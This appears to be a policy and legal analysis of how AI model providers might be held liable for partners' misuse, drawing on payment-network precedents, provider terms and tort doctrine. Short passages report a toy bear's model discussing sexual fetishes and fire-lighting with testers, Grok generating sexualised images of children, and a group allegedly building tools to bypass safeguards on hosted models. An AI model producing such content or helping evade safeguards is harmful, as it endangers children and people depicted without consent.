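Complaints pushed sellers out of their banks but did much less to stop them from selling, since the figures in the last row are almost the same. Among pharmacies, accounts with complaints were a little less likely to be a seller's last, at 4 of 32 compared with 26 of 141. Brand owners chose whom to report, so the groups may have differed from the start. A seller that moved to a new bank could still lose weeks of business and the money its old bank was holding, which may have been more than $1 million in many cases.

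The campaign against pirated software did far more damage. One large software maker reported every seller it could find, then reported their new accounts too. For six of the 16 software accounts that drew complaints, no successful purchase followed, and someone announced on a Russian-language forum that all the sales programmes had closed. Banks had little reason to accept a client whose next account would also draw a complaint.

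The surviving sellers adapted in several ways:

- **They screened customers.** Fourteen pharmacy programmes phoned to confirm orders, and some asked for identity documents, which made test purchases harder. It also drove away real customers. One marketer complained that only about 10 per cent of orders were still going through.
- **They avoided the complainant.** Two software sellers removed the products of the company that was reporting them and went on selling pirated copies of other companies' software. Some pharmacies replaced Viagra with its generic equivalent.
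- **They disguised the sales.** At the start of the study, close to 90 per cent of pharmacy payments carried the correct business code. By the last two months, about 70 per cent carried a false one, such as groceries or cosmetics. One software seller ran payments through a Spanish car-hire company's account.
- **They tried other payment methods.** These included bank transfers, PayPal and Bitcoin, apparently with little success.

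McCoy and colleagues concluded that occasional complaints raise a seller's costs, but only persistent complaints shut the seller down. Park's later dissertation, *Active Data Collection Techniques to Understand Online Scammers and Cybercriminals* (2016), found that cutting off payments also hampered services that knock websites offline for a fee. McCoy co-supervised the dissertation, so these results come from a fairly small circle of researchers. The results also concern sellers who depended on card payments from strangers.

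### Pornhub loses its card payments

The networks used their power most famously in December 2020, when they withdrew from Pornhub. Payment Expert (2026), a trade publication, credits the withdrawal with the mass removal of videos and stricter checks on content. This is broadly right, but the New York Times article had already put the site under pressure. Pornhub announced on 8 December that only verified users could upload, and Visa and Mastercard cut it off two days later. The mass removal followed on 14 December. The card ban probably explains why Pornhub went as far as deleting most of its library, though it wasn't responsible for the whole change.

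The withdrawal also took income from performers who had verified their identity, sold lawful videos through the site and had no part in the abuse. In a 2023 complaint to the FTC, the American Civil Liberties Union similarly argued that Mastercard's 2021 rules harmed sex workers who were doing legal work.

Visa kept processing payments for MindGeek's advertising arm, TrafficJunky, for another 20 months. It suspended that business in August 2022, six days after a judge let a claim against Visa proceed, and said the ruling had created uncertainty about TrafficJunky's role. Mastercard did the same. Nothing about the advertising had obviously changed in those six days, so the ruling is the most likely reason for the suspensions.

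### When officials apply the pressure

A government that can't easily ban a business may be tempted to ask the business's bank to drop it. In 2013 the US Justice Department began Operation Choke Point, an investigation of banks and processors that handled payments for fraudulent merchants. Its first case, against a North Carolina bank, ended in a $1.2 million settlement and closely resembled the FTC cases against processors.

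The Justice Department's Operation Choke Point caused trouble because it became mixed with bank supervision. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which supervises many US banks, had published a list of merchant types that it associated with higher risk. The list included both Ponzi schemes and lawful trades such as payday lending, coin dealing and firearms sales. Critics argued that banks responded by closing accounts without looking for fraud. The FDIC withdrew the list in 2014, and the Justice Department said in 2017 that the operation was over. The number of lawful businesses that lost accounts because of the operation remains disputed, partly because banks seldom have to explain why they close an account.

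A clearer case of official pressure reached a federal appeals court in 2015. Thomas Dart, the sheriff of Cook County, Illinois, wanted to shut down the adult section of Backpage, the classified advertising site in the Salesforce case. He wrote to Visa and Mastercard on official notepaper, demanding that they stop letting people buy the advertisements with their cards. Within days both companies had cut off the whole site, including sections that had nothing to do with sex.

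In *Backpage v. Dart*, Judge Richard Posner held that Sheriff Dart had probably violated the First Amendment by using threats to suppress advertisements he had no power to ban. Visa said it had not felt threatened, but the court didn't accept that the companies had acted freely. It ordered Dart to stop the threats, but did not order Visa and Mastercard to resume serving Backpage, because Backpage hadn't sued them.

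Dart was right to worry about what Backpage was selling. In 2018 the federal government seized the site, and its chief executive pleaded guilty to conspiracy and money laundering. But the payment ban would have affected lawful advertisers because of one official's letter, with no hearing. The decision leaves private companies free to choose their customers, so a model provider that drops a partner because of abuse is in a different position from one that does so because an official threatened it.

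### Games disappear from Steam and itch.io

In July 2025, Collective Shout, an Australian campaign group, urged payment companies to stop serving platforms that sold games depicting rape and incest. Valve, which owns the games shop Steam, removed hundreds of adult titles, according to the gaming site Gaming Amigos, and banned games that might break its payment processors' rules. The Post Millennial's *Visa, Mastercard threaten to stop providing payment services for Steam, Itch.io* reported Valve's explanation that losing a payment method would stop customers from buying other games too. A smaller shop, itch.io, hid all its adult games from search while it reviewed them, including many that nobody had complained about.

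Valve said Mastercard had pressured it to remove NSFW games from Steam. Mastercard replied in *Clarifying recent headlines on gaming content* (2025) that it had not evaluated any game or demanded restrictions, and that it allows "all lawful purchases". PC Gamer's *Remember when Mastercard pressured Steam to remove a bunch of NSFW games?* offers an explanation that fits both accounts: Mastercard was not directly involved in the removals, but the processors between the two companies insisted on them because of Mastercard's rules.

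Valve said the processors had cited Rule 5.12.7, which covers illegal transactions and anything Mastercard believes "damages or may damage the goodwill or reputation" of the company. It's hard to reconcile this wording with a promise to allow every lawful purchase. Processors may be fined if they misjudge what the rule covers, so they have good reason to read it broadly. Game developers have nobody to appeal to, because each company in the chain can say the next one is responsible.

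### The campaign against "debanking"

American policy has since turned against this kind of caution. On 7 August 2025, President Trump signed an executive order on "debanking", which means closing or refusing accounts because of a customer's views or lawful business. The order told regulators to avoid considering reputation risk and to identify banks that had unlawfully debanked customers (Berger, Huber and colleagues, *President Trump Issues Executive Order on Fair Banking*, 2025).

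In April 2026 two of the main bank regulators, the FDIC and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), issued a binding rule on reputation risk. They can no longer penalise a bank over that risk, or encourage it to close an account because of a customer's political or religious views or because the customer's lawful business is out of political favour, according to the OCC's *Agencies Issue Final Rule to Prohibit Use of Reputation Risk by Regulators* (2026). Choke Point's critics had wanted something like this for years. The rule restrains the regulators but doesn't itself require a bank to keep a customer.

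In a letter on 26 March, the FTC (2026) warned Visa that refusing service over political or religious views could be an unfair practice. Andrew Ferguson, the agency's chairman, added that Visa must not "countenance unlawful debanking by members" of its network. The FTC also sent letters to Mastercard, PayPal and Stripe. Payments Dive noted that the agency cited no specific infractions.

Ferguson's letter also lists cases in which the FTC sued payment companies for keeping bad merchants too long. The two positions are compatible in principle, since fraud isn't a political view. In practice, a bank has to judge a merchant before anyone has proved anything, and it can now get into trouble for wrongly keeping the merchant or wrongly dropping it. The letter gives little help to Steam's developers, because adult games usually aren't political or religious statements. But it also says that Visa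 may break the law if it withdraws service in a way that is inconsistent with its own terms, which is a good reason to write clear rules and follow them.

### The attorneys general ask about deepfakes

On 22 August 2025, fifteen days after Trump's order, 47 state and territory attorneys general asked Visa, Mastercard, American Express, PayPal, Google and Apple to drop more merchants, in this case sellers of tools for making sexual deepfakes (State Attorneys General, 2025). They asked how the companies find such sellers and remove their ability to take payments, and sought a commitment to do more. They wanted the companies to look for offenders instead of waiting for a report, and cited the withdrawal from Pornhub as a precedent. They also acknowledged that some companies had already acted. One example in their footnotes was Civitai, a site for sharing image models, which had lost its card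 processor.

The letter was polite and stressed the companies' free-speech rights, probably with cases like Dart's in mind. The South Carolina Attorney General, who signed the letter, was less careful in *Attorney General Alan Wilson demands payment platforms stop enabling predators* (2025), which told the companies to stop or "face potential legal consequences". A deepfake seller who sued would no doubt quote that sentence, but would be a much less sympathetic plaintiff than a lawful advertiser, since sexual images made without consent are illegal in many states.

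Mastercard told Payments Dive that it investigates when it sees or learns of "specific instances" of unlawful activity. This was already its practice, and the attorneys general had asked for more. The other five companies did not immediately respond.

The next test came four months later, when Grok began producing sexualised pictures of children on X. Researchers found 101 in a sample of 20,000 Grok images, the basis of the estimate that the Tennessee teenagers' lawyers cite. The Verge's *Payment processors were against CSAM until Grok started making it* contrasted the payment companies' long record of aggressive policing with their response to Grok. A network loses almost nothing by dropping an obscure "nudify" site. X sells subscriptions and advertising that are mostly lawful, and its owner had close ties to the administration that was warning payment companies about debanking. Either X's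 lawful business or its owner's political ties might explain the difference, though neither is related to how much harm the pictures caused.

States have made similar requests about other products. Once a company shows it can close a market, officials with very different aims will ask it to do so. The California Attorney General says states worked with card companies in the early 2000s to reduce online cigarette sales to young people, and a coalition has now asked for the same help with illegal e-cigarettes. The law firm Steptoe mentions 11 attorneys general who supported a special merchant code for gun shops, which many other states oppose.

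### How model providers compare

The photo-app company depends on a card network and a model provider, and either could cut it off. The consequences would be quite different.

| | Card networks | Model providers |
|---|---|---|
| Number of firms | Two dominate in most Western countries, and few banks accept high-risk merchants | Several large providers, plus many companies that host open-weight models |
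| Time needed to switch | Days or weeks for a new merchant account | Often less than a day, or longer if the partner has fine-tuned a model |
| What the firm sees of the harm | The amount, the merchant and a business code | With hosted access, the prompt and the picture |
| Middle layer | Acquirers, which vet merchants and pay for their failures | Sometimes a cloud platform or reseller, with no standard duty to pay |
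| Way out | False codes, front companies or cryptocurrency, all of which cost sales or add risk | Open weights, which nobody can switch off |
| Who can appeal | A bank can ask the network to review a fine; a merchant depends on its bank | The partner, if the provider offers an appeal; its users have to rely on the partner |

To find out which bank a website used, Levchenko and colleagues had to buy something and wait for the transaction record. A provider that hosts its model has a large advantage because it can usually identify the partner from the key used for each request.

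An AI provider has much less power to stop the misuse it sees than an acquirer does. Payment controls hurt the spam sellers because a new bank was hard to find and the old one was holding their money. An AI partner can replace a cancelled key quickly, especially if it uses a routing service such as OpenRouter. The provider also has no partner revenue to withhold, because it bills the partner, whereas an acquirer collects the merchant's revenue and can keep some of it back. The provider could ask risky partners for a deposit, but they could switch to another provider instead.

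Open-weight models weaken the comparison further. A spam pharmacy that lost its bank could try Bitcoin, but most of its customers wouldn't follow. The photo app could move to a version of Stable Diffusion on a rented server, and its customers might not notice, because they would see the same app and logo and pay with the same card. For this kind of harm, losing the card account would probably hurt the company more than losing the model. The comparison works better for a product that needs abilities only a few hosted models have, because the partner then has fewer alternatives.

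AI also has no full equivalent of the acquirer. Mastercard doesn't need to know millions of shops because it can fine the acquiring bank that does. A cloud platform that resells a model could play this role if its contract required it to vet the apps and pay a fine when it failed. Without the fine, the platform would know its customers as an acquirer does but have little of the acquirer's motive to act. Steam's experience suggests that if the provider's rule is vague and the fine is large, the platform will drop lawful apps as well.

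A shared list of banned partners would keep an app dropped by one provider from simply signing up with the next. It would do nothing about apps that run open-weight models, and it would have the same problems as MATCH. A photo editor that lost its access because a few users got past its filters might spend years on the same list as an app that advertised undressing people in photos. Mastercard has a modest safeguard in its programme for merchants accused of coercing customers. After a repeat accusation, it lists the merchant as under investigation, and it deletes the entry if the accusation isn't confirmed. Any list of AI partners would need at least that safeguard, and a way for a partner to challenge an entry without relying on the company that added it.

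## Do contract controls protect a provider or expose it?

Mastercard enforces its rules on shops through contracts with their banks, whereas a model provider usually has a contract with the partner itself. The provider can therefore set rules for the photo app and cut it off for breaking them. These rules can prevent harm and help the provider recover its losses, but the woman in the photo-app example could also cite them as evidence that the provider had power over the app.

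### What partners agree to

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI (now trading as SpaceXSI) all publish standard terms for businesses that build on their models. The comparison below draws mainly on OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* and *Usage Policy*, Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2026) and SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* (2026). Some of the OpenAI entries come from the May 2025 version of its Services Agreement. According to ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks changes to company terms, a newer version took effect on 1 January 2026, so those details may have changed.

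| Term | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | SpaceXSI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted uses | Apps for the public, but no non-consensual intimate content | Products for the public, but no sexually explicit content | Business use, but no apps likely to attract under-18s | Building the model into the partner's own product |
| Resale | No trade in accounts or keys; services offering direct model access need approval | Only with Anthropic's approval | Left to Google's general API terms | Only as part of the partner's own product |
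| Branding | Neither company may use the other's name without permission | Chatbots must disclose that they are AI but need not name Claude | Left to the general terms | Neither company may use the other's name without permission |
| Checks on partners | Partner must give accurate account details | Partner must help verify its identity and use | Google may review apps with looser safety settings | Both companies must cooperate in investigating breaches |
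| Flow-down | Partner must not let users break the rules | Users must follow the policy, and the partner must warn them about errors | Partner is responsible for how others use content it shares | Partner must bind users to terms that are at least as protective |
| Monitoring | Automated and manual | Automated detection and enforcement by a safety team | Logs paid traffic to detect abuse | Optional |
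| Data retention | May keep abusive content after the contract ends | May keep data from certain models despite a zero-retention deal | A "limited period" for paid traffic | Normally up to 30 days; at most an hour with zero retention |
| Suspension | For breaking the rules, usually with notice | On reasonable belief that the partner or a user broke the rules | Left to the general terms | Usually after two business days to fix the problem; none for illegal activity |
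| Indemnity from the partner | Claims about its app, its content or a breach | Claims about its inputs or a breach of policy | Left to the general terms | Claims about its product, its use of outputs or a breach |
| Indemnity from the provider | Intellectual property claims | Intellectual property claims | Left to the general terms | Intellectual property claims |
| Liability cap | One year's payments, with exceptions | One year's fees, except for indemnities | Left to the general terms | One year's fees, with exceptions |

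OpenAI once checked apps much more closely, and the changelog in its usage policies records an app review process in 2022. That October, OpenAI let developers launch without waiting for approval, and in November it stopped requiring them to register their apps, saying it would monitor for violations instead. OpenAI's *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026) brings back approval for "model-access intermediaries", services that let others use its models directly. An ordinary app that uses a model for a feature doesn't need this approval, so the photo app could still launch without it.

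When a model is resold through a cloud service, the provider's rules can reach businesses whose use of the model it normally can't see. AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock* passes on several of Anthropic's conditions, including its resale ban, to businesses that use Claude through Amazon's cloud. But under Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms*, Anthropic normally has no access to what those businesses send or receive. The exception is for "Covered Models", which Anthropic designates and whose data it can keep and review even when a customer has a zero-retention agreement.

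Privacy terms can also limit what a provider sees when it runs the model itself. SpaceXSI tells partners to send personal data only through its zero-retention service, and a photograph of an identifiable person is normally personal data. The photo app would therefore need to use a service that keeps no copies "for any purpose, including safety, debugging, or legal compliance". SpaceXSI could still block a request while processing it, but it would have no copy of the picture to review after the woman complained.

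Google Cloud's *Abuse monitoring*, as it stood in September 2025, had a different gap. Google did not log prompts for abuse monitoring if a customer had an invoiced billing account, as large businesses commonly do, and other customers could ask to opt out. This makes commercial sense, but a large partner can expose far more people to harm than a small one.

### Why these terms don't bind the woman

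A contract normally binds only the companies that agreed to it. The woman in the photo-app example didn't accept the provider's terms or use the app, so she isn't bound by the liability cap, the arbitration clause or the waiver of a jury trial. The terms only divide the loss between the companies. For some injuries, the EU directive discussed earlier also forbids contracts that limit what a victim can recover.

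Suppose the photo-app company pays the provider $3,000 a month under terms like SpaceXSI's, and the woman wins $500,000 from the provider. The terms cap liability at a year's fees, here $36,000, but the cap applies to claims between the two companies, so she can collect the full $500,000. The provider can then demand repayment under the photo-app company's indemnity, which the cap doesn't limit either. If the photo-app company has only $20,000, the provider loses the other $480,000.

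The indemnity may not protect the provider even if the partner has money. Texas law governs SpaceXSI's terms, and Texas courts generally refuse to make one company pay for another's negligence unless the contract expressly provides for it. The partner's indemnity covers claims about its product but doesn't mention SpaceXSI's own negligence. Anthropic's terms exclude claims from indemnity to the extent they arise from the indemnified company's own violations of law or breach of contract. So an indemnity is most useful when the provider has done little wrong, which is also when it is less likely to lose the case.

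The protection that providers offer partners is narrower. It mainly covers intellectual property claims, so it wouldn't help the photo-app company with a privacy suit. Under OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), a partner loses protection for a copyright claim over an output if it disabled or ignored relevant safety features. This gives partners a reason to keep those features on, but only a weak one if they have no assets to lose.

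### The Kumma bear

The case of Kumma, a talking teddy bear made by the Singapore company FoloToy, tested these arrangements in November 2025. Kumma was one of several AI toys covered in *Trouble in Toyland 2025*, a report by the consumer group US PIRG Education Fund. The bear ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o by default, but its owner could select other models, including one from the French company Mistral.

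With GPT-4o, Kumma discussed sexual fetishes and role play in detail after the testers raised the subject. With the Mistral model, it explained how to light a match, according to the technology site Futurism. Both answers are alarming from a children's toy, and they suggest that the problem wasn't confined to one supplier. They don't show which model was safer, because they came from different conversations. FoloToy relied heavily on the underlying model, whichever it was, to keep the toy's answers suitable for a child.

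The day after the report came out, OpenAI said it had suspended the developer for violating its policies. FoloToy stopped selling its products and announced a safety audit. It resumed sales before the end of the month, saying it had strengthened its safeguards. Futurism reported that FoloToy's control panel now offered OpenAI's newer GPT-5.1 models.

A menu entry doesn't show who supplied the model. OpenAI may have restored FoloToy's account, or FoloToy may have bought access through another company. If OpenAI restored the account, it made a new decision, knowing specifically what had gone wrong. In a later lawsuit over the same toy, it would then need to explain what it had checked before restoring access.

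### What OpenAI could have noticed earlier

OpenAI had dropped app registration three years earlier, so it had no routine form on which FoloToy would have described the bear. But FoloToy's requests probably included instructions describing the character, since a model doesn't talk like a teddy bear by default. An automated check could flag accounts whose instructions mention a children's toy and whose replies trigger a sexual-content filter. Each signal is common on its own, but together they would justify having someone review the account.

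The length of a conversation would have been another clue, because PIRG found that safeguards on the toys it tested tended to weaken in longer ones. A new request often includes the earlier messages, so a provider can see a conversation drift even if it saves nothing between requests.

Privacy rules can also limit the evidence a provider keeps. OpenAI's *Under 18 API Guidance* currently tells developers to set up zero data retention before processing personal data from children under 13, so OpenAI would keep the least evidence about products for the youngest children. The guidance may have been different in 2025, and it isn't publicly known which retention setting FoloToy used. There are good reasons not to store a small child's conversations, but a provider that accepts such products could compensate by testing them before launch, which requires no children's data.

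PIRG found the problem by talking to the bear, without access to any server logs. The provider's simplest check would have been to buy the bear and do the same. A provider could also run this test on a sample of toys that advertise its model. Google avoids part of the problem by barring Gemini API developers from making apps aimed at under-18s or likely to attract them. The ban is clear, but Google would still have to notice a toy that broke it.

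### Access sold outside the contract

A ban is even harder to enforce if the provider doesn't know who its customer is, as with the "shadow APIs" that Zhang and colleagues studied. In February 2026 Anthropic described commercial proxy services that sold access to Claude in places where Anthropic doesn't offer it. Anthropic said one network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at the same time and mixed attempts to copy Claude's abilities with ordinary customers' requests. When Anthropic closed one account, another could replace it.

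Other sellers use stolen access. In a lawsuit that became public in January 2025, Microsoft accused a group of using customers' stolen credentials to reach its hosted OpenAI models. Microsoft alleged that the group built tools to get around the safeguards and resold access to people who made harmful images, including sexual images of celebrities. The customers whose credentials were stolen might not have known what was happening on their accounts.

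Nobody has a reliable estimate of this market's size. Much of the evidence comes from model companies, which see only the accounts they catch and have an interest in blaming outsiders for misuse. The companies have responded with more specific rules. Anthropic now bans services that route requests through consumer subscriptions or misrepresent which product is making the request. OpenAI's approval rule for intermediaries should help it identify legitimate resellers but not criminals, who won't apply.

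A provider deceived by one of these sellers has a good defense to any claim that requires proof of knowledge, and the contract adds little to that defense. It matters more when the provider discovered the network and whether it then closed the accounts or kept collecting the fees. Anthropic makes each customer responsible for all activity under its account, which may help Anthropic recover money from a business that was careless with a key, but doesn't affect the rights of someone shown in a picture made with that key.

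### How the right to supervise became a ground for liability

Clauses that let a provider monitor and suspend partners create a legal risk for the provider. Vicarious liability for copyright infringement requires both control and direct profit, and these clauses can help prove control.

American courts developed this rule partly through cases about dance halls. A hall's owner could be liable when a band played songs without permission, even if the band was an independent contractor and the owner hadn't chosen the music. The owner could control the performance and made money from the dancers. Courts treated an ordinary landlord differently because the landlord collected a fixed rent and didn't supervise the premises.

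In *Shapiro, Bernstein v. H.L. Green* (1963), a federal appeal court applied the rule to a chain of department stores. Green let another company run the record counters in its stores for 10 or 12 per cent of their sales. The company sold pirated records without Green's knowledge. Their agreement required the company and its staff to follow Green's rules and let Green dismiss staff. The court held Green liable, relying on these terms and its share of the sales. A model provider's flow-down clause and usage-based fees look similar enough to be a concern.

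*Fonovisa v. Cherry Auction* (1996) extended this reasoning to a flea market in Fresno where stallholders sold counterfeit music. The sheriff had seized more than 38,000 recordings. Cherry Auction, which ran the market, rented out the stalls and could remove any seller for any reason. It took no percentage of sales, but it earned money from admission, parking and food, and the cheap recordings drew customers. The appeal court let the record company's claim proceed.

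Five years later the same court considered Napster, an early file-sharing service that reserved the right to block users at its discretion. The court held that "the reserved right to police must be exercised to its fullest extent" to avoid vicarious liability. But it limited Napster's duty to policing the file names in its own index, which Napster could search, because Napster couldn't read the contents of users' files.

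SpaceXSI reserves the right to monitor its services, block particular requests and end a contract on 30 days' notice. A copyright owner would quote all three clauses as evidence of control. The provider could cite a 2007 ruling that Google's right to drop a website from its advertising programme didn't give it control over the copying on that site, because the copying could continue without Google's advertisements. This defence suits a cloud company that sells only storage or advertising, but it is weaker for a provider whose own model makes the infringing picture, because that provider can prevent the picture by refusing the request.

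Deleting the clauses wouldn't help such a provider much, because courts consider its practical ability to stop infringement as well as its contractual rights. It would still run the servers, read incoming requests and hold the access key. It would also lose its clearest ground for closing an abusive partner's account. The provider could still dispute that it profited directly from the infringement.

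The rule covers only copyright. To hold the provider vicariously liable for invading her privacy, the woman would usually have to show that the partner was acting as its agent or employee.

### Franchise standards and daily control

Franchising raises a similar question, because a franchisor sets detailed standards for businesses it doesn't own. In *Patterson v. Domino's* (2014), a teenager who worked at a Domino's franchise in California said an assistant manager had sexually harassed her. She sued Domino's and the franchise owner's company, which went bankrupt.

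Domino's had extensive rules about food, uniforms and the running of its restaurants, and sent inspectors to check compliance. The California Supreme Court held by four votes to three that these controls didn't make Domino's liable for the harassment. A franchisor has to protect a common brand, and can do so without becoming the employer of everyone who works for its franchisees. Domino's would have been liable only if it had kept or taken over general control of matters such as hiring, discipline and the relevant day-to-day behaviour of the staff. The franchisee handled those matters, both under the franchise agreement and in practice.

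The dissenting judges thought a jury should have heard the owner's testimony that a Domino's representative told him to get rid of the accused manager. The majority didn't think this showed general control over staffing, but evidence of more such orders might have changed the result.

The decision suggests that a usage policy, an inspection and the power to end the contract don't make a partner the AI provider's agent. The provider comes closer to making the partner its agent if its staff write the photo app's system prompt, approve every new feature and decide which user complaints to answer. Calling the partner an "independent contractor", as SpaceXSI does, is useful evidence but not decisive, because courts look at how the companies actually work together.

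The comparison is generous to a provider that hosts its model. Domino's didn't employ the manager or direct his conduct towards the teenager, while a provider's own machines generate the harmful picture. Some courts outside California ask whether the franchisor controlled the specific thing that caused the harm. Under that test, the woman would argue that the provider controlled the model and its filters. *Patterson* therefore helps the provider most when the harm starts with the partner's side of the business, such as a misleading advertisement or a missing age check.

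White-labelling reduces one risk that franchisors face. A customer who reasonably believes that a franchise belongs to the parent company can sometimes sue the parent on that basis. If branding terms keep the provider's name out of the photo app, users can't easily claim to have relied on it. But victims also won't know to complain to the provider, so it loses a useful source of warnings.

### When safety work creates a duty

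A provider can also be liable for its own carelessness in carrying out safety work. Section 324A of the Restatement (Second) of Torts covers a company that takes on a service for somebody else and should recognise that the service is necessary to protect third parties. If it performs the work carelessly and someone suffers physical harm, it can be liable when at least one of these is true:

- Its carelessness increased the risk.
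- It took over a duty that the other company owed to the injured person.
- The harm occurred because the other company or the injured person relied on the work.

Suppose a provider offers to test a talking bear before launch. Its staff chat with the bear for five minutes, find nothing wrong and tell the toymaker that it has passed, so the toymaker cancels its own tests. A month later, after a long conversation, the bear tells a child how to light a match, and the child is burned. The child's family could argue that the provider tested the bear carelessly and the toymaker relied on the result. If the provider had only reserved the right to test the bear and never done so, this claim would be much weaker.

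A toymaker could more easily claim to have relied on a provider's promise to audit than on a reserved right to do so, although courts differ on whether a promise alone is enough for liability if the provider never starts the audits. OpenAI "reserves the right" to audit organisations that serve minors, whereas Anthropic says that it "will periodically audit" them and may suspend those that don't adopt its safeguards when asked. Anthropic's *Child safety guidance for developers* also says that the company monitors API use for violations, but makes developers responsible for safeguards in their own products.

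Courts also limit the duty to what the company took on. In *Artiglio v. Corning* (1998), women with silicone breast implants sued Dow Chemical, which had researched the safety of silicone for Dow Corning, the implants' maker. The California Supreme Court held that Dow Chemical had not undertaken to make the implants safe by doing this research. Similarly, testing a model for dangerous chemical advice shouldn't make its developer responsible for the safety of every teddy bear that uses it. A provider can strengthen this argument by telling the partner in writing what it tested, for how long and with which settings.

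The physical-harm requirement is a serious obstacle for the woman in the photo-app example, because her injury is mainly distress and humiliation. The Tennessee teenagers face a similar difficulty with the negligent-undertaking claim in the original complaint against xAI. The theory suits toys, medical tools and companion apps better than image editors.

### Do courts reward a provider for having policies?

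Providers can reply, with some support, that courts treat written policies as evidence of care. Loan contracts that banned unlawful conduct helped Colbeck defeat the claims about its loans to MindGeek, and eBay defended itself successfully against Tiffany after spending as much as $20 million a year on trust and safety. But eBay had also acted on Tiffany's reports, and the spending would have been much less persuasive if it hadn't.

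A company's own rules can count against it too. Many American courts let a jury consider them as evidence of what reasonable care required, but don't treat every breach as negligence. This compromise is sensible because if every breach were negligence, a provider that promised to answer complaints in a day and took two would be worse off than one that promised nothing. The jury can still consider that a provider had a rule against sexual images but left ten complaints about them unanswered.

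Exceptions need particular care because reviewing them gives the provider detailed knowledge of the partner. OpenAI may exempt specific partners from some restrictions after reviewing the proposed use and its safeguards, and Google may review apps that use looser safety settings. A written review can show that the provider took the risk seriously, but approving an app whose purpose is obviously abusive would be worse for the provider than never having looked. An exception for a partner that has shown its use is safe is very different from the one Visa allegedly gave MindGeek.

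Evidence law partly protects a provider that improves its safeguards after an accident. In federal court, a plaintiff generally can't use a later safety measure to prove that the provider was negligent or its product defective. But the judge may admit the evidence for other purposes, including to prove control if the provider disputes it. If a provider suspended a partner after an injury and then told the court it had no power over that partner, the plaintiff could use the suspension to show that it did.

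### Which terms work only if the provider enforces them

Some contract terms protect a provider with little effort on its part. A liability cap limits what the partner can claim, and a ban on using the provider's name makes it harder for users to say they relied on that name. But if nobody enforces a ban on sexual images, it mainly proves that the provider foresaw the abuse.

The same is true of flow-down clauses. SpaceXSI requires partners to have enforceable terms with their users, and it could check this in minutes by asking the photo-app company for a copy before opening its account. Checking whether the partner enforces those terms takes longer, but SpaceXSI could ask how many users the partner suspended last month and compare that number with how many requests SpaceXSI's own filters refused.

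Monitoring helps only if somebody reads the alerts and has the authority to act on them. A provider should also record why it suspended an account or left it open, since an unexplained decision is poor evidence of careful judgment, especially if the account stayed open. Zero retention makes this harder because it can erase the proof that a partner's user made a forbidden request and that the provider refused it. If its privacy terms allow, a provider could keep a count of refusals for each account without keeping the prompts or pictures.

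Providers need more restraint when writing audit clauses. A provider with five people to inspect 10,000 partners shouldn't promise to inspect them all. It would do better to name the partners it will check, such as those that make toys and companion apps for children, and then check them.

The value of a partner's indemnity depends more on whether the partner can pay than on enforcement. The half-dozen people behind the photo app can promise to cover any loss, but they can't pay $500,000. Before issuing an API key, a provider could require the partner to carry insurance that covers this kind of claim and confirm with the insurer that the policy exists.

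## Does liability make a provider more careful or teach it not to look?

The photo-app company has about $20,000, so a court can't take much more than that, however much harm the company causes. Suppose a better filter would cost $30,000 and prevent a $500,000 injury. The filter is well worth the money, but the company loses less by going without it. Economists call such a defendant "judgment-proof". Hua and Spier, in *Holding Platforms Liable* (2024), credit Steven Shavell with the first rigorous analysis of the problem, in 1986. Shavell found that people with few assets take too little care and do risky things too often.

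Normally it makes sense to hold the wrongdoer responsible, because the wrongdoer can prevent the harm most easily. A user, for example, need only leave a colleague's photograph alone. Spier and Van Loo (2025), in *Foundations for Platform Liability*, accept this but point out that it does little good when wrongdoers are anonymous, abroad or broke. They think the case for making an intermediary pay is strongest when the victim is a bystander. A customer who expects to be hurt will go elsewhere, which gives a business some reason to protect her. The woman in the photo-app example was never a customer, so neither the partner nor the provider loses a sale when she is harmed.

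### When a gatekeeper is worth suing

Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, used the term "gatekeeper liability" for liability imposed on private parties who can disrupt a wrong by refusing to cooperate with the wrongdoer. Accountants and lawyers whose clients commit fraud are typical examples. Kraakman thought this kind of liability works best under four conditions:

- Ordinary penalties don't deter the wrongdoers.
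- The gatekeeper has too little reason of its own to step in.
- The gatekeeper can stop the wrong reliably, even if the wrongdoer looks for another supplier.
- The law can get the gatekeeper to detect the wrong at a reasonable cost.

A provider that hosts the photo app's model probably meets the first two conditions. Reliability is harder to meet, because the app can switch to an open-weight model. Cost depends on how many partners the provider has to check and how many of them are harmful.

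Writing about copyright in 2003, William Landes and Douglas Lichtman found indirect liability more attractive when the harm is large, when suing one supplier replaces many lawsuits against individuals, and when the supplier can cheaply change its product without spoiling lawful uses. By that standard, making a provider block nude edits of uploaded photographs is easier to justify than making it investigate every partner, because the filter costs little to apply to one more app, while each new partner needs a new investigation.

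### Honest customers may leave first

Hamdani's *Gatekeeper Liability* (2003) raised the main economic objection. If a gatekeeper has to pay for its clients' wrongs and can't tell good clients from bad ones, it has to charge everyone more, which "may drive out only law-abiding clients". Hamdani also recognised that liability gives gatekeepers a reason to monitor, so the result depends on which effect is larger.

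Spier and Van Loo summarise a similar problem that Spier and Bruce Hay found with guns. If manufacturers must pay for shootings, the price of a gun rises for hunters and criminals alike. If criminals are willing to pay more than hunters, the hunters stop buying first. The average buyer then becomes more dangerous, which pushes the price up again.

Hua and Spier built a formal model of a platform that serves safe and harmful firms. A higher price keeps the harmful firms out if they value access less than the safe ones do, but if they value it more, the platform has to find and block them. An app that undresses people in photos may well earn more per picture than one that changes backgrounds, so a model provider shouldn't rely on price alone.

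In their model, blocking a harmful firm is profitable for the platform when θ*w* is greater than *p*, where *p* is the fee the firm pays, θ is the chance that it causes harm, and *w* is the damages the platform would then owe. Without liability, *w* is zero, so the platform loses a fee each time it catches and blocks a harmful firm.

Too much liability instead makes the platform too willing to block firms, because it counts the fee it loses by blocking a firm but not the profit the firm loses. Hua and Spier therefore find that the best level of liability can be lower than the harm the firms leave unpaid. They assume that lawsuits cost nothing and that everyone can see how hard the platform looks for harmful firms, but neither is true of model providers.

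### A provider with 1,000 partners

Suppose a provider has 1,000 partners and earns $10,000 a year from each. Twenty of them would each cause $1 million of harm and be unable to pay for any of it. The provider can review a partner for $2,000, and reviewing all 1,000 would catch 16 of the 20 before they hurt anyone.

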